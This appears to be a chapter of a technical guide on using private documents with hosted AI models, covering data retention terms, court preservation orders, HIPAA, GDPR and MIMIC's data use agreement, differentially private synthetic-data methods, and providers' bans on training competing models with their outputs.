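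Google Cloud customers who want zero data retention have to take several steps. These include turning off caching, setting one API to stop storing conversations, and avoiding the features that connect Gemini to Google Search and Google Maps, which store queries for three and 30 days respectively. Google also logs flagged prompts from customers on its standard online terms, but by default it exempts those with a negotiated master agreement.

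The largest exception to zero retention applies to the newest models. Since June 9, 2026, Anthropic has kept all prompts and outputs for at least 30 days from the models it designates as *Covered Models*, which now include every version of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic says this is because some attacks can be seen only across many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations on a forbidden prompt. Zero retention can also hide misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a platform that gave virologists in unsupported countries access to Claude and used a zero-retention service to conceal what they sent.

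Regulated companies objected to the new rule. Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models, and banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt them, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. OpenAI responded on August 19 with *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. The customer stores the data, and automated software looks for patterns of misuse across interactions. OpenAI receives only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

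Anthropic announced a similar system on September 1, described in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Activity records can stay in the customer's own cloud account, and warnings go to the customer's staff instead of Anthropic's. Anthropic began offering the system in phases in autumn 2026. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their internal business applications. CX Today's headline therefore overstates the change, since Anthropic dropped the requirement for some customers but kept 30 days as the default.

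OpenAI may also withdraw zero retention for particular models and customers after written notice. It would then keep the customer's content in encrypted logs that human reviewers cannot read or, where it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, let staff read content that its classifiers had flagged. Google Cloud keeps a log of every prompt and response for 30 days when customers use Claude Fable or OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra or Luna, unless the model's developer grants an exemption.

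### When a court stops deletion

A court can order a provider to keep data beyond its own retention period. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023 and later sought ChatGPT's logs as evidence that the model had reproduced its articles. On May 13, 2025, Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in the federal court in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including chats that users had deleted. Sidney Stein, the district judge in the case, upheld the order in June.

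The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and API customers without a zero-retention agreement, but not ChatGPT Enterprise or ChatGPT Edu. A hospital on the ordinary API that sent a note on May 14 could have expected OpenAI to delete the note by mid-June, but OpenAI had to keep the model's answer, including anything it quoted from the note.

OpenAI's duty to preserve new logs ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement that Wang approved on October 9, but the company still had to keep the logs it had already saved. That November, Wang separately ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million de-identified conversations from individual ChatGPT accounts. Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

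A promise to delete business customers' data after 30 days did not protect it, but zero retention did, because OpenAI had no stored copy to preserve.

### What HIPAA and GDPR allow

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, applies to hospitals, insurers and the companies that handle patient data for them. It calls identifiable patient data "protected health information". A model provider that processes this data for a hospital is the hospital's business associate, and the two must sign a business associate agreement, which limits how the provider may use the data and requires it to report breaches. Without the agreement, sending a patient's note to a hosted model generally breaks the law, even if the provider would delete the note immediately.

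OpenAI and Anthropic both sign these agreements, but only for parts of their services. Under OpenAI's *Healthcare Addendum*, customers may send patient data only through an approved account and only to services that are eligible for zero retention, which rules out the batch service. Anthropic's API also rejects batch requests from hospitals on its HIPAA arrangement. Anthropic warns customers not to put patient information in the templates that define an answer's format, because it caches these separately with weaker protection. For example, a developer would break this rule by listing patients' names as the permitted answers to a question.

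HIPAA does not require zero data retention. Anthropic treats its HIPAA arrangement as an alternative to zero retention, under which it may store data with encryption, access controls and audit logs. Hospitals can therefore use even its newest models through the HIPAA-ready API, according to *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*.

A business associate agreement covers who may handle the data, but not whether the hospital may use it to train a model. A hospital can often train a model to improve its own operations without asking patients. For research, it usually needs their authorisation or a waiver from an ethics or privacy board. HIPAA no longer applies once the hospital has removed 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, dates and phone numbers, and has no reason to think the rest could identify someone. It also stops applying if an expert certifies that the risk of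 identification is very small. Removing identifying information reliably from free text is hard.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data of every kind and gives health data extra protection. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data is the controller, and a provider that works on its instructions is a processor. Their contract must bind the provider to those instructions, and the provider needs the controller's authorisation to use subcontractors. If the data leaves the European Economic Area, the controller needs a further legal ground, such as the European Commission's standard contractual clauses or a Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately. In July 2023 the Commission adopted such a decision for US companies that join the EU-US Data Privacy Framework.

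Customers can reduce transfers abroad by choosing where the provider stores and processes their data. OpenAI does both within Europe for customers it has approved for stricter retention controls, and charges 10% more for this on models released since March 5, 2026. In the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and several other countries, it offers only local storage, so it may process the text elsewhere. US authorities can still demand locally stored data, because the CLOUD Act of 2018 covers data that American companies hold abroad.

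GDPR does not forbid a processor to store data for 30 days, although CX Today attributes regulated companies' objections partly to the regulation. Anthropic's customers described more practical problems. They have to notify their own customers and update contracts when they add a company that holds their data. Many also work under rules about who may read certain documents, such as privileged legal material and drug-safety reports.

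As with HIPAA, the contract does not settle whether the data may be used for a new purpose. A hospital that collected notes to treat patients needs a legal basis for using them to train a model, and a specific exception for health data, even if it does all the work on its own computers.

### When the owner forbids sharing

MIMIC is a set of databases of hospital records from the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and researchers around the world use it to develop medical AI. Its data use agreement prevents researchers from sending the records to a model provider, even though HIPAA no longer does because MIMIC's makers have removed the patients' identities.

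PhysioNet, the research archive that distributes MIMIC, gives access to individual researchers, who each take a course on research with human subjects, sign the agreement and promise not to share access to the data with anyone else. In April 2023, PhysioNet explained that this promise prohibits sending the records through the APIs of companies such as OpenAI or entering them into ChatGPT. A provider's assurances about training and deletion do not change this, because the provider has not signed the agreement and the researcher has no right to give it access.

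PhysioNet pointed researchers to some hosted services, such as Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure OpenAI, and asked those who used Azure to opt out of human review so that Microsoft's staff would not see the records. Such conditions may be harder to meet with the newest models. On Google Cloud, the default logging for Claude Fable and the GPT models lets authorised employees read flagged prompts, so a researcher would probably need an exemption before sending MIMIC records to these models.

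The agreement also affects datasets and models that researchers derive from the data. According to MIMIC's documentation, researchers should treat these as sensitive and share them only through PhysioNet under the same agreement. If a researcher used a hosted model to turn MIMIC notes into question-and-answer pairs, they could not publish the pairs openly.

Companies face the same problem with ordinary documents. A factory can decide for itself whether to send a provider the manual for a machine it designed. If it bought the machine and received the manual under a confidentiality agreement, it needs the manufacturer's permission.

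### Providers that passed users' requests on

All these safeguards assume that the company receiving a document also processes it. In its September 2026 misuse report, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese developers had broken that assumption while collecting training data from Claude, as part of campaigns involving many millions of exchanges.

Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and displayed the answers as if Kimi had written them. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests in ten days and found that Moonshot had saved at least some of the exchanges for training. One user, whom Anthropic judged likely to be affiliated with the Chinese military, submitted surveillance footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. An engineer building a system for a state-owned company revealed internal code and working passwords from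 several Chinese firms.

DeepSeek did the same to a narrower group, users of coding tools such as Claude Code or OpenCode. It identified them by text in their requests and relayed some of those requests to Claude Opus. One came from an IT operator handling data from an agency associated with Russia's defence ministry, and contained working credentials for a government database.

Xiaomi saved users' sessions with its own MiMo models and later replayed them through Claude to make training data. The sessions contained names, contact details and company information from hundreds of users. Many of these users had reached MiMo through routing services, which pass requests to many different models. Anthropic had no indication that the sessions included Americans' data, though people in the United States and Europe commonly use these services.

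Anthropic competes with all three companies and is the only source for these findings, which it based on its own logs and attribution of accounts. It did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*, a related US intelligence advisory named six Chinese firms, and Beijing rejected its claims.

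If the account is right, Moonshot's and DeepSeek's privacy policies did not cover how Anthropic handled their users' requests. Anthropic's investigators examined those requests closely enough to describe them in public, although the users had no contract with Anthropic. Kimi and DeepSeek are open-weight models, so anyone who ran them on their own machines avoided this risk.

### What a business contract changes

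Some private data can be used with hosted models. Anthropic designed its new safeguards with more than 100 companies, many of them in finance, healthcare and law. Wells Fargo, for example, wanted to keep the logs in its own environment under its own encryption keys while Anthropic's software looked for misuse.

A business contract rules out training on the customer's data by default and can cut storage time to almost nothing. It also includes the agreements that HIPAA and GDPR require between a hospital and its provider. But someone could still steal the data, flag it for review or demand it in court. Subcontractors add to the risk. In November 2025, OpenAI disclosed that an attacker had stolen the names and email addresses of some API customers from Mixpanel, an analytics company it used. The stolen data did not include prompts or outputs.

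| Documents | Is a business contract enough? |
|---|---|
| A company's own repair manual | Usually |
| A US hospital's notes, for its own operations | Usually, if it includes a business associate agreement and the hospital avoids excluded features |
| European patients' notes, for training a model | No, the hospital also needs a legal basis for that use |
| A supplier's manual under a confidentiality agreement | No, unless the supplier's agreement allows it |
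| MIMIC records | No, unless the service also meets PhysioNet's conditions |

Small developers have fewer of these options. OpenAI and Anthropic decide who qualifies for zero retention, and Google exempts customers with a negotiated agreement from its logging of flagged prompts. A large bank can get all of these terms, but a student or a new company may have only the standard ones.

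## Making training data from private documents without exposing them

Developers who are not allowed to send documents to a provider can still generate training data from them. They can remove identifying details first, run an open-weight teacher on their own machines, fine-tune a text generator under a mathematical privacy limit, or guide a hosted model using only noisy statistics of the documents.

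Private text can leak at two points. The provider may see it while generating the data, and the trained student model may reproduce it in its output to anyone who uses it. Running the teacher model locally removes the first risk but not the second.

### Removing identifying details

Software or staff find and replace the names, addresses, dates and numbers in each document, then send the edited text to a hosted model. The provider sees everything they missed, and this method sets no limit on how much that can be.

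Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, checked about 12,000 requests from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They found at least a thousand sensitive passages, even though the site's operators had tried to remove all personal information before publishing the conversations. The paper cites an earlier test in which GPT-4 overlooked some personal information in more than 20% of documents. Human reviewers may catch more, but they have to read the private documents. Even a passage without any identifier can reveal who it is about to a reader who already knows something about that person.

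Realistic replacements protect privacy better than blanks. If a tool replaces every name but one with "[NAME]", the missed name is obvious, but if it uses invented names, readers can't tell which one is real. *Controlled Generation for Private Synthetic Text* (Zhao and Field, 2025) applied this idea to European court cases. A small open-weight model received three real cases, each with a list of its identifiers, and then a list of invented identifiers to use in writing a new case. About 3% of the generated passages contained a real identifier, compared with 50% when the model received the cases without the lists. Blocking the model from writing any identifier listed for the real cases reduced the rate to zero, but experts had marked those identifiers by hand, and the count left out indirect clues such as a person's occupation. The new cases also shared much of their wording with the originals.

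### Running the teacher locally

A developer who runs an open-weight teacher model on their own machines can use the documents unaltered without sending anything to a provider. This requires the hardware to run the model, and the teacher may be weaker than the best hosted models.

*To See is Not to Master* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to private code libraries, the collections of functions that companies write for their own programmers. Models don't see these libraries in training, and showing them the documentation helps less than one might expect. LLaMA 3.1 8B solved 8.1% of tasks for one library on the first attempt without documentation, and 13.1% when the prompt described every function needed.

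Asking a model to write training examples directly from the documentation also worked poorly. Of 200 examples by DeepSeek-V3, 74% used fewer than four of the library's functions and 46% contained obvious runtime errors. Zhang and colleagues' method, PriCoder, builds up to harder examples and discards the faulty ones:

1. A script picks one to five functions, and the model writes a programming task and a solution from their descriptions. Each function's weight in the draw is 1/(c + 1)^0.7, where c is the number of accepted examples that already use it. A function with nine examples has a fifth of the weight of an unused one.
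2. The model merges two or three accepted examples into a harder one that combines their functions.
3. A script checks that the code is valid and runs it against at least three tests that the model has written. A model then judges whether the task is realistic and the solution meets it.

Each model generated its own training data, 6,000 examples for one library and 20,000 for the other. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt.

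| Model | Library | Before training | With ideal documentation | After PriCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | ndonnx | 20.4 | 38.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | numba-cuda | 10.6 | 18.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | ndonnx | 23.4 | 52.6 | 48.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | numba-cuda | 16.0 | 25.0 | 35.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | ndonnx | 15.9 | 30.4 | 32.3 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | numba-cuda | 8.1 | 13.1 | 23.6 |

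The training changed scores on two general programming tests by between −6.4 and +0.4 points, so some models became slightly worse at ordinary programming.

Both libraries are public. Zhang and colleagues chose recent ones that the models were unlikely to know, so the experiment shows that a model can learn an unfamiliar library from data it generates itself, but it does not test whether the library stays secret. PriCoder is meant to make the model remember the library, so a company would have to guard the trained model as closely as the code.

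### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can affect what a procedure publishes. The procedure, M, has to involve some randomness. It is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

Suppose a hospital publishes something computed from its records, and a particular result would have a 1% chance of appearing without Anna's record. With her record included, the chance is at most 2.7% at ε = 1 and at most 20% at ε = 3, ignoring δ, a small allowance for cases where this bound fails. Researchers usually set δ well below one divided by the number of records.

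The limit also applies to what an attacker can conclude. If an attacker initially thinks Anna's record is equally likely to be in the data or not, seeing the result can change those odds by a factor of at most e^ε.

| ε | e^ε | Highest certainty an attacker can reach, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% |
| 6 | 403 | 99.8% |
| 10 | 22,026 | over 99.99% |

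These are worst cases, and real attacks usually learn much less. Still, a guarantee at ε = 10 promises very little on paper.

The definition protects single records. If a patient has 20 notes in a dataset and each note counts as a record, ε for all the patient's notes together is 20 times larger, which means weaker protection. Developers can avoid this by treating all of one person's notes as a single record, but this requires more noise.

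Differential privacy is useful for training data because its guarantee still holds after further processing. Once a procedure has produced a differentially private dataset, the developer can send it to a hosted model, publish it or train on it without weakening the guarantee.

### Fine-tuning a generator with differential privacy

The usual way to apply differential privacy to text is to fine-tune a language model on the private documents with a modified training method, DP-SGD, and then have the model write new documents. In ordinary training, each example changes the model's weights. DP-SGD limits the size of each example's contribution, adds random noise to the sum of the contributions, and tracks the total privacy loss. The model therefore learns little from any one document, and it can write any number of new documents without further privacy loss. However, the limits and the noise also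 remove useful information.

Yu and colleagues used this method in 2024 to replace users' requests with synthetic ones. They fine-tuned LLaMA 13B on 180,000 real Chatbot Arena requests and had it write a million new ones. The mix of topics didn't match the real requests, so they added a filter. They sorted the synthetic requests into 1,000 groups by meaning, counted how many real requests fell closest to each group, and added noise to the counts. They then kept synthetic requests in proportion to the noisy counts. An average group had 180 real requests and the noise was typically about 10, so the counts remained accurate. The filter raised ε only from 5.94 to 5.98.

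GPT-3.5 Turbo then wrote the answers. A company using this method would send OpenAI only the synthetic requests. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on the requests and answers, then had GPT-4 compare the fine-tuned model's answers with those of a LLaMA 7B trained on public instructions.

| Training data | ε | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Real requests, no privacy protection | none | 68.9% |
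| Synthetic requests, filtered | 5.98 | 67.8% |
| Synthetic requests, filtered | 2.91 | 65.6% |
| Synthetic requests, unfiltered | 5.94 | 62.7% |
| Real requests and answers, trained with noise | 5.94 | 60.7% |

Training on the real pairs with noise did worst, probably because answers are much longer than requests and are harder to protect.

*Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The method gives a model about 250 prompts at once, each containing one private document and a request for similar text. At every step it caps and averages the 250 sets of scores for the next token and draws one token from the average, so no single document can have much influence. Each token uses up some of the privacy budget. By the paper's formula, 250 documents are enough to generate roughly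 100 tokens at ε = 1. When a prompt with no private document gives nearly the same prediction for the next token, the method uses that prediction instead, which takes nothing from the budget. On film records in a fixed format, this raised the output at ε = 1 from 94 records to 893.

Earlier methods of this type had produced fewer than ten examples. Amin and colleagues produced between 2,500 and 200,000, enough to train a small classifier, though the best fine-tuned generators still gave better results. In practice, the method has to run locally because it needs the model's scores for every possible token, which hosted services generally do not return, and because its prompts contain the private documents. *Privacy Preserving In-Context-Learning Framework for Large Language Models* (2025) continues this line of work.

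### Private Evolution

In *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1*, Lin, Gopi and colleagues (2023) introduced Private Evolution, a method for models that a developer can reach only through an API. They assumed that the provider could not be trusted, so they applied differential privacy to every request it receives. They tested the method on images, and other researchers adapted it to text in 2024.

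Suppose a bank wants synthetic versions of 1,000 complaint letters. The first request to the hosted model contains nothing private, for example "Write a letter of complaint to a bank", and the bank collects a set of generated letters. On its own computers, the bank converts every letter, real and generated, into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Each real letter then votes for the generated letter nearest to it. The bank adds random noise to the vote counts and sets any count below a threshold to zero. With five generated letters, noise of about 10 and a threshold of 20, a round might look like this:

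| Generated letter | Votes | After noise | Share of the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed mortgage | 520 | 513 | 51% |
| Card fraud | 310 | 322 | 32% |
| Rude staff | 160 | 165 | 17% |
| Broken cash machine | 8 | −4 | 0 |
| Lost umbrella | 2 | 11 | 0 |

The bank draws letters in these proportions and asks the hosted model for variations of each. The variations become the new candidates, the bank repeats the vote with the real letters, and the process continues for perhaps ten rounds. In Lin and colleagues' full version, the bank also generates a few variations of each candidate before the vote and measures each real letter's distance to their average, because the next round will consist of variations.

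Each real letter contributes one vote per round, so adding or removing a letter changes one count by 1. Voting T times reveals as much as voting once with the noise divided by √T. For example, ten rounds with noise of 10 reveal as much as one round with noise of about 3.2.

The provider learns the general subject from the opening prompt. After that it sees letters that its own model wrote, and can tell which ones the bank chose and how often. Those choices depend on the real letters only through the noisy counts, and the guarantee covers every round. The provider does not receive a real letter, an exact count or an embedding, but only if the bank runs the embedding model itself, because a hosted embedding service would have to read every letter. Lin and colleagues tested the method only with models on their own machines.

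On a standard set of small photographs, Private Evolution at ε = 0.67 matched the image quality that the best earlier method had reached at ε = 32. It did worse on microscope images of lymph nodes. Votes can only choose among images the generator already produces, and the generator had learned from photographs that look nothing like these. A classifier trained on the synthetic lymph node images was right about 80% of the time, compared with 91% for one trained on images from a fine-tuned generator.

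The text version, which *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) explains step by step, has the same weakness. According to *MAPLE* (2026), a poor starting set can add many rounds, because each round changes the text only a little. Newer methods produce the text differently. *DP-RFT* (2026) trains the generator by reinforcement learning under differential privacy. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) adds noise to averages of the documents' embeddings and uses a second model to turn the noisy averages back into text.

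A simpler method is to send only summary statistics. Ito, Hsu and Ogata (2026), in *Training-Free Private Synthesis with Validation*, computed noisy counts and averages from three years of school data. They gave these to several language models with a description of the data's format, and each model wrote a program that generated artificial pupils. Four researchers then analysed the artificial data, and on average only 36% of their findings held when checked against the real records.

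*Private Seeds, Public LLMs* (Ma and Rajtmajer, 2026) describes a method that keeps the output closer to the originals but has a narrower privacy guarantee. A script masks obvious identifiers in a private post, and a local model writes several summaries of it. The script scores each summary for similarity to the post, adds noise to the scores and picks the summary with the highest result. A second model, which may be a hosted one such as GPT-4o-mini, writes variations of that summary, and filters remove those that resemble the original post too closely.

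Differential privacy here covers only the choice among the summaries. The summaries come straight from the private post, and the provider receives one of them. The scores run from 0 to 1, and by Ma and Rajtmajer's formula the noise at ε = 4 is about 1.2 for their collection of Reddit posts. The choice is therefore close to random, but any of the summaries would still describe the same person's post. The main results also use no noise. In them, a small model trained on text from GPT-4o-mini correctly predicted 32.8% of the next words in real posts, compared with 19.9% for the text version of Private Evolution. When noise was added, Private Evolution did better on this measure with GPT-4o-mini.

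### Why differentially private text loses facts

The results from 2024 looked good partly because the tests were easy. Amin and colleagues, for example, asked whether a classifier could sort film reviews into positive and negative, which current models do well without any private data. *ContinuousBench* (Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that a model cannot pass without learning something from the documents. One of its two document collections describes invented creatures, and the other consists of news published after the model's training ended. Each scored fact appears in at least about 200 documents, so a private method should in principle be able to learn it.

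The four-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 generated the synthetic text and was then trained on it, so the results did not depend on a stronger teacher model. The table shows the percentage of questions the model answered correctly.

| Training data | Invented creatures | News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 14.1 |
| Original documents | 96.4 | 70.4 |
| Synthetic, no privacy protection | 92.5 | 65.5 |
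| Synthetic, ε = 100 | 13.7 | 20.6 |
| Synthetic, ε = 10 | 3.9 | 5.8 |

Most of the knowledge disappeared even at ε = 100, where the formal guarantee is practically meaningless. The style survived much better: on a 0-to-1 scale of similarity to the original collection, the creature texts scored 0.83 without privacy protection and 0.73 at ε = 10. Liu and colleagues suggest that DP-SGD's cap is partly responsible for the lost knowledge. The model predicts unfamiliar names poorly, so they produce large weight updates, which the cap cuts more than it cuts those from ordinary words. Training the model with DP-SGD directly on the original documents, without generating synthetic text, did only slightly better.

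Private Evolution did not transfer knowledge from the private documents. After training on its output at ε = 10, a smaller Gemma model answered 0.2% of the creature questions correctly, down from 1.0% before training, and 9.2% of the news questions, down from 9.6%. The generator had no information about the creatures, so none of its candidate texts described them correctly and voting could not select an accurate one. The method also generated about 70 texts for each one it kept.

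Yu and colleagues' result is still plausible because their synthetic requests only had to reproduce the kinds of things people ask for, while GPT-3.5 Turbo supplied the knowledge in its answers. A hospital could similarly use a differentially private generator to capture the topics and phrasing of its doctors' questions, but it could not expect the method to teach a student model the contents of its treatment guidelines.

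### What the student remembers

A student trained on text from private documents can memorise parts of that text, and a user may be able to extract them with the right prompt. This can happen even if the documents never left the organisation. If the synthetic dataset is differentially private, the same privacy guarantee applies to any student trained on it.

| Method | What the provider sees | Limit on what the student can reveal |
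|---|---|---|
| Removing identifiers, then using a hosted teacher | Everything the tool missed | None |
| Local open-weight teacher | Nothing | None |
| Generator fine-tuned with differential privacy | Synthetic text, if the developer sends it out for answers | Formal |
| Private prediction on a local model | Nothing | Formal |
| Private Evolution | Its own model's texts and the noisy choices among them | Formal |

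In *Exploring The Empirical Privacy Landscape of Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2026) measured what the student model had memorised. They generated 5,000 artificial patient records and added 100 more that each contained a made-up drug name, such as "Mabsartinib". Some of these appeared once in the training data and others up to 64 times. After fine-tuning two open-weight models, they measured the probability each model gave the drug name after the start of the record or after a question about that patient's medication. Because the names were made up, a model could give one a high probability only if it had memorised it.

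Models learned the most about medical records from ordinary fine-tuning, but they also leaked heavily. Removing names and addresses first hardly helped, because the secrets were drug names, which the removal tool did not look for. Goldfish, which leaves about a quarter of the tokens out of what the model has to learn, kept most of the skill but protected the secrets poorly. DP-SGD at ε = 8 protected the secrets well, even those that appeared 64 times, for which the formal guarantee offers almost no protection. However, it reduced skill more than most of the other methods did.

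The best balance came from having a language model rewrite each record before training. The model kept the drug names when asked only to paraphrase. When asked to replace rare or distinctive details with plausible invented ones, it changed "Mabsartinib" to imatinib, a real cancer drug, but kept common conditions such as high blood pressure. Students trained on these rewrites leaked less and usually learned more than students trained on plain paraphrases. The method has no formal privacy guarantee, and it could teach students false medicine, since a rewritten record may pair a drug with a condition it does not treat.

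Stronger rewriting models generally protected the secrets better, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best. But GPT-5.5 is a hosted model, so a hospital that used it would send OpenAI every record in full. Qwen3.5-4B, which can run locally, gave weaker protection, although student models trained on its rewrites learned more.

Zhao and colleagues also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to compare each original record with its rewrite. The model's privacy scores closely matched the leakage they later measured in the students (rank correlation 0.89), but the rewrites it rated higher for quality tended to produce less capable students (−0.64). A developer could therefore use a model to screen rewrites for privacy but would have to train a student to find out whether they are useful. The screening model has to read the original records, so if those cannot be sent outside the organization, it too would have to run locally.

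## What providers' terms forbid

A developer who can afford a hosted model and has the right to send it all the necessary documents still needs the provider's permission to train on its outputs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the company behind Grok all restrict this. Most use a competing-model clause, which bans customers from using the service or its outputs to develop models that compete with the provider's. Anthropic's help article *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* describes such restrictions as standard practice in the industry. But the wording varies enough that a project one provider allows can breach another's contract.

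### The main contracts

The terms for developers and businesses differ from those for personal accounts. OpenAI's Services Agreement of May 1, 2025 bans business customers from using outputs to "develop artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". The earlier *Business Terms* had the same ban. A newer version of the Services Agreement has applied since January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026).

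As of November 2026, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers to access the service to "build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". Google forbids developers to use the Gemini API to "develop models that compete with the Services".

SpaceXSI (SpaceX Super Intelligence), which makes Grok, published its earlier terms under the name xAI. The business version of its *Terms of Service* (2026) bars customers from training any AI system on outputs, whether or not the system competes with SpaceXSI. Cognition, which makes the coding tool Windsurf, combines both approaches in its *Enterprise Terms of Service*.

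| Provider | Version | What the customer may not do | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | May 1, 2025 | Use outputs to develop competing models | Classifiers and embedding models that stay in-house; fine-tuning OpenAI's own models |
| Anthropic | In force November 2026 | Access the service to build competing products or train competing models | Uses that Anthropic expressly approves |
| Google (Gemini API) | 2025 | Use the service to develop competing models | None in the clause |
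| SpaceXSI | October 27, 2026 | Train any AI system on outputs | Uses that an order form permits |
| Cognition | Undated | Use the service or outputs to build competing products or train any AI model | Uses that Cognition approves in writing |

Google has narrowed its restrictions on model development, while xAI has broadened its own. Google's *Generative AI Additional Terms of Service* (2023) barred the use of its services to "develop machine learning models or related technology", with no mention of competition. By May 2024, its Gemini API terms banned only the development of competing models, and ConductAtlas still found a ban on competitive model development in May 2026. An earlier version of xAI's *Terms of Service* for businesses restricted products "similar to or competitive with" its own services. The current version restricts all training on outputs.

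Personal accounts are also restricted. OpenAI's consumer terms for the EU, last updated in May 2026, ban using outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI, according to ConductAtlas' *No Use of Output to Compete with OpenAI* (2026). Some consumer terms go further. An archived version of Anthropic's consumer terms bans developing competing products, including training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models", which could mean that all model training counts as competing. ConductAtlas interprets Google's general terms as banning the use of AI-generated content from its services to develop machine learning models, but notes that Google does not define exactly which content this covers.

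### Restricting the service or restricting the outputs

OpenAI and SpaceXSI restrict what customers do with outputs, while Anthropic and Google restrict what customers use the service for. The distinction matters when the provider's text never enters the training data, or when someone other than the developer generated that text. It makes no difference in the usual case, where a developer collects answers and trains a model on them.

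Anthropic's restriction on using the service covers every kind of help a hosted model can give, including planning the project and fixing its bugs. OpenAI's restriction on using outputs covers such help only if the developer uses some of the returned text to build the model. Almost everything a hosted model does for a customer arrives as text, so in practice OpenAI's clause is nearly as broad. SpaceXSI's ban applies to any model but covers only using outputs "to train" it.

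OpenAI's agreement defines output as what its services return in response to the customer's own input, and it excludes responses generated for other users. Read literally, the ban therefore does not cover GPT answers that a developer downloads from a public collection, even if the developer has an OpenAI account.

The contracts also contain related bans that apply whether or not the customer competes with the provider. OpenAI forbids "model extraction or stealing attacks" as a form of reverse engineering. It also prohibits buying or transferring API keys and getting around rate limits. Anthropic forbids customers from duplicating its services. Google's ban on replication covered only the underlying models in May 2024, but its 2025 terms cover any component of its services, including the underlying data. A large project that sets out to copy a model could break one of these rules even if nobody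 sells the result.

### What counts as competing

The OpenAI and Anthropic contracts and Google's API terms do not define "compete". One possible test is whether customers would buy the new model instead of the provider's. Another is whether it does the same kind of work.

These tests can give answers a developer might not expect. Mansuri and colleagues trained a small model on GPT-4o's labels so that a hospital could stop paying for the API. That model takes sales away from OpenAI, although it can only sort radiology reports. If doing the same kind of work counted as competing, almost any text-processing tool would compete with a general-purpose model, since customers already pay for Claude or GPT to summarise documents and sort messages.

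In its help article, Anthropic allows models trained on Claude's outputs for sentiment analysis, content categorisation, summarisation, information extraction, semantic search and anomaly detection. It prohibits general-purpose chatbots and models designed for open-ended text generation. OpenAI's contract similarly exempts models that mainly "categorize, classify, or organize data", but only if the customer does not distribute or sell them to others.

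Which models count as competing also depends on what the provider sells. Google's clause refers to its developer services, such as the Gemini API and Google AI Studio, while OpenAI's refers to all its products and services, a growing list. The 2026 agreement covers ChatGPT for Clinicians, so a start-up that trains a medical assistant on OpenAI's outputs now competes with a specific OpenAI product. If the start-up trained its model before that product existed, it could argue that the model was not a competing one when it was developed, but each retraining on new outputs would raise the question again.

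### Who is bound, and for how long

A contract binds the customer who accepted it, and providers also make that customer responsible for others. OpenAI's customers must not let their end users break the rules, and they are responsible for affiliated companies that use their account. Anthropic's customers must not support anyone else's attempt to train a competing model. SpaceXSI's customers must not let any third party train on outputs, so a customer who published a set of Grok's answers under a licence allowing any use would probably breach the contract even if no one had yet trained a model on them.

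Someone who only receives the outputs usually has no contract with the provider. In an August draft review of AI coding tools, the Apache Software Foundation (2026), which oversees many open-source projects, examined whether any restrictions apply to people who later use the generated code. The reviewers found none for the ordinary services of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They did find restrictions for Windsurf, whose ban on competing products applies to the output itself, and for Google's answers that draw on live search results. On Google's cloud platform, customers, end users and third parties may not train on those results, whether or not their model competes with Google's.

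The contracts are less clear about what happens after a customer leaves. Anthropic's list of sections that outlast the contract omits the one with the competing-model clause, but it ends with a general provision for any term that must survive to serve its purpose. OpenAI's list also omits its restrictions, but ending the agreement does not cancel obligations that have already arisen. A developer could argue that it may use old outputs freely once it closes its account, but a provider would answer that the developer collected them under a promise not to train competing models on them.

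Terms can also change while a developer is collecting data. Anthropic can generally revise its terms with 30 days' notice, but changes do not apply retroactively. A dataset built over a year might therefore fall under two versions. Developers can track which version applies by recording when they generated each batch and saving a copy of the terms in force that day.

### Getting permission

Under their clauses, Anthropic can expressly approve an otherwise forbidden use, Cognition can do so in writing, and SpaceXSI can do so in an order form, the document that records a business purchase. OpenAI's clause mentions no such approval, but its agreement gives order forms priority over the standard terms where the two conflict. A large customer could therefore negotiate an exception. The standard online purchase does not offer that chance, so small developers are at a disadvantage, as they are with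 zero data retention.

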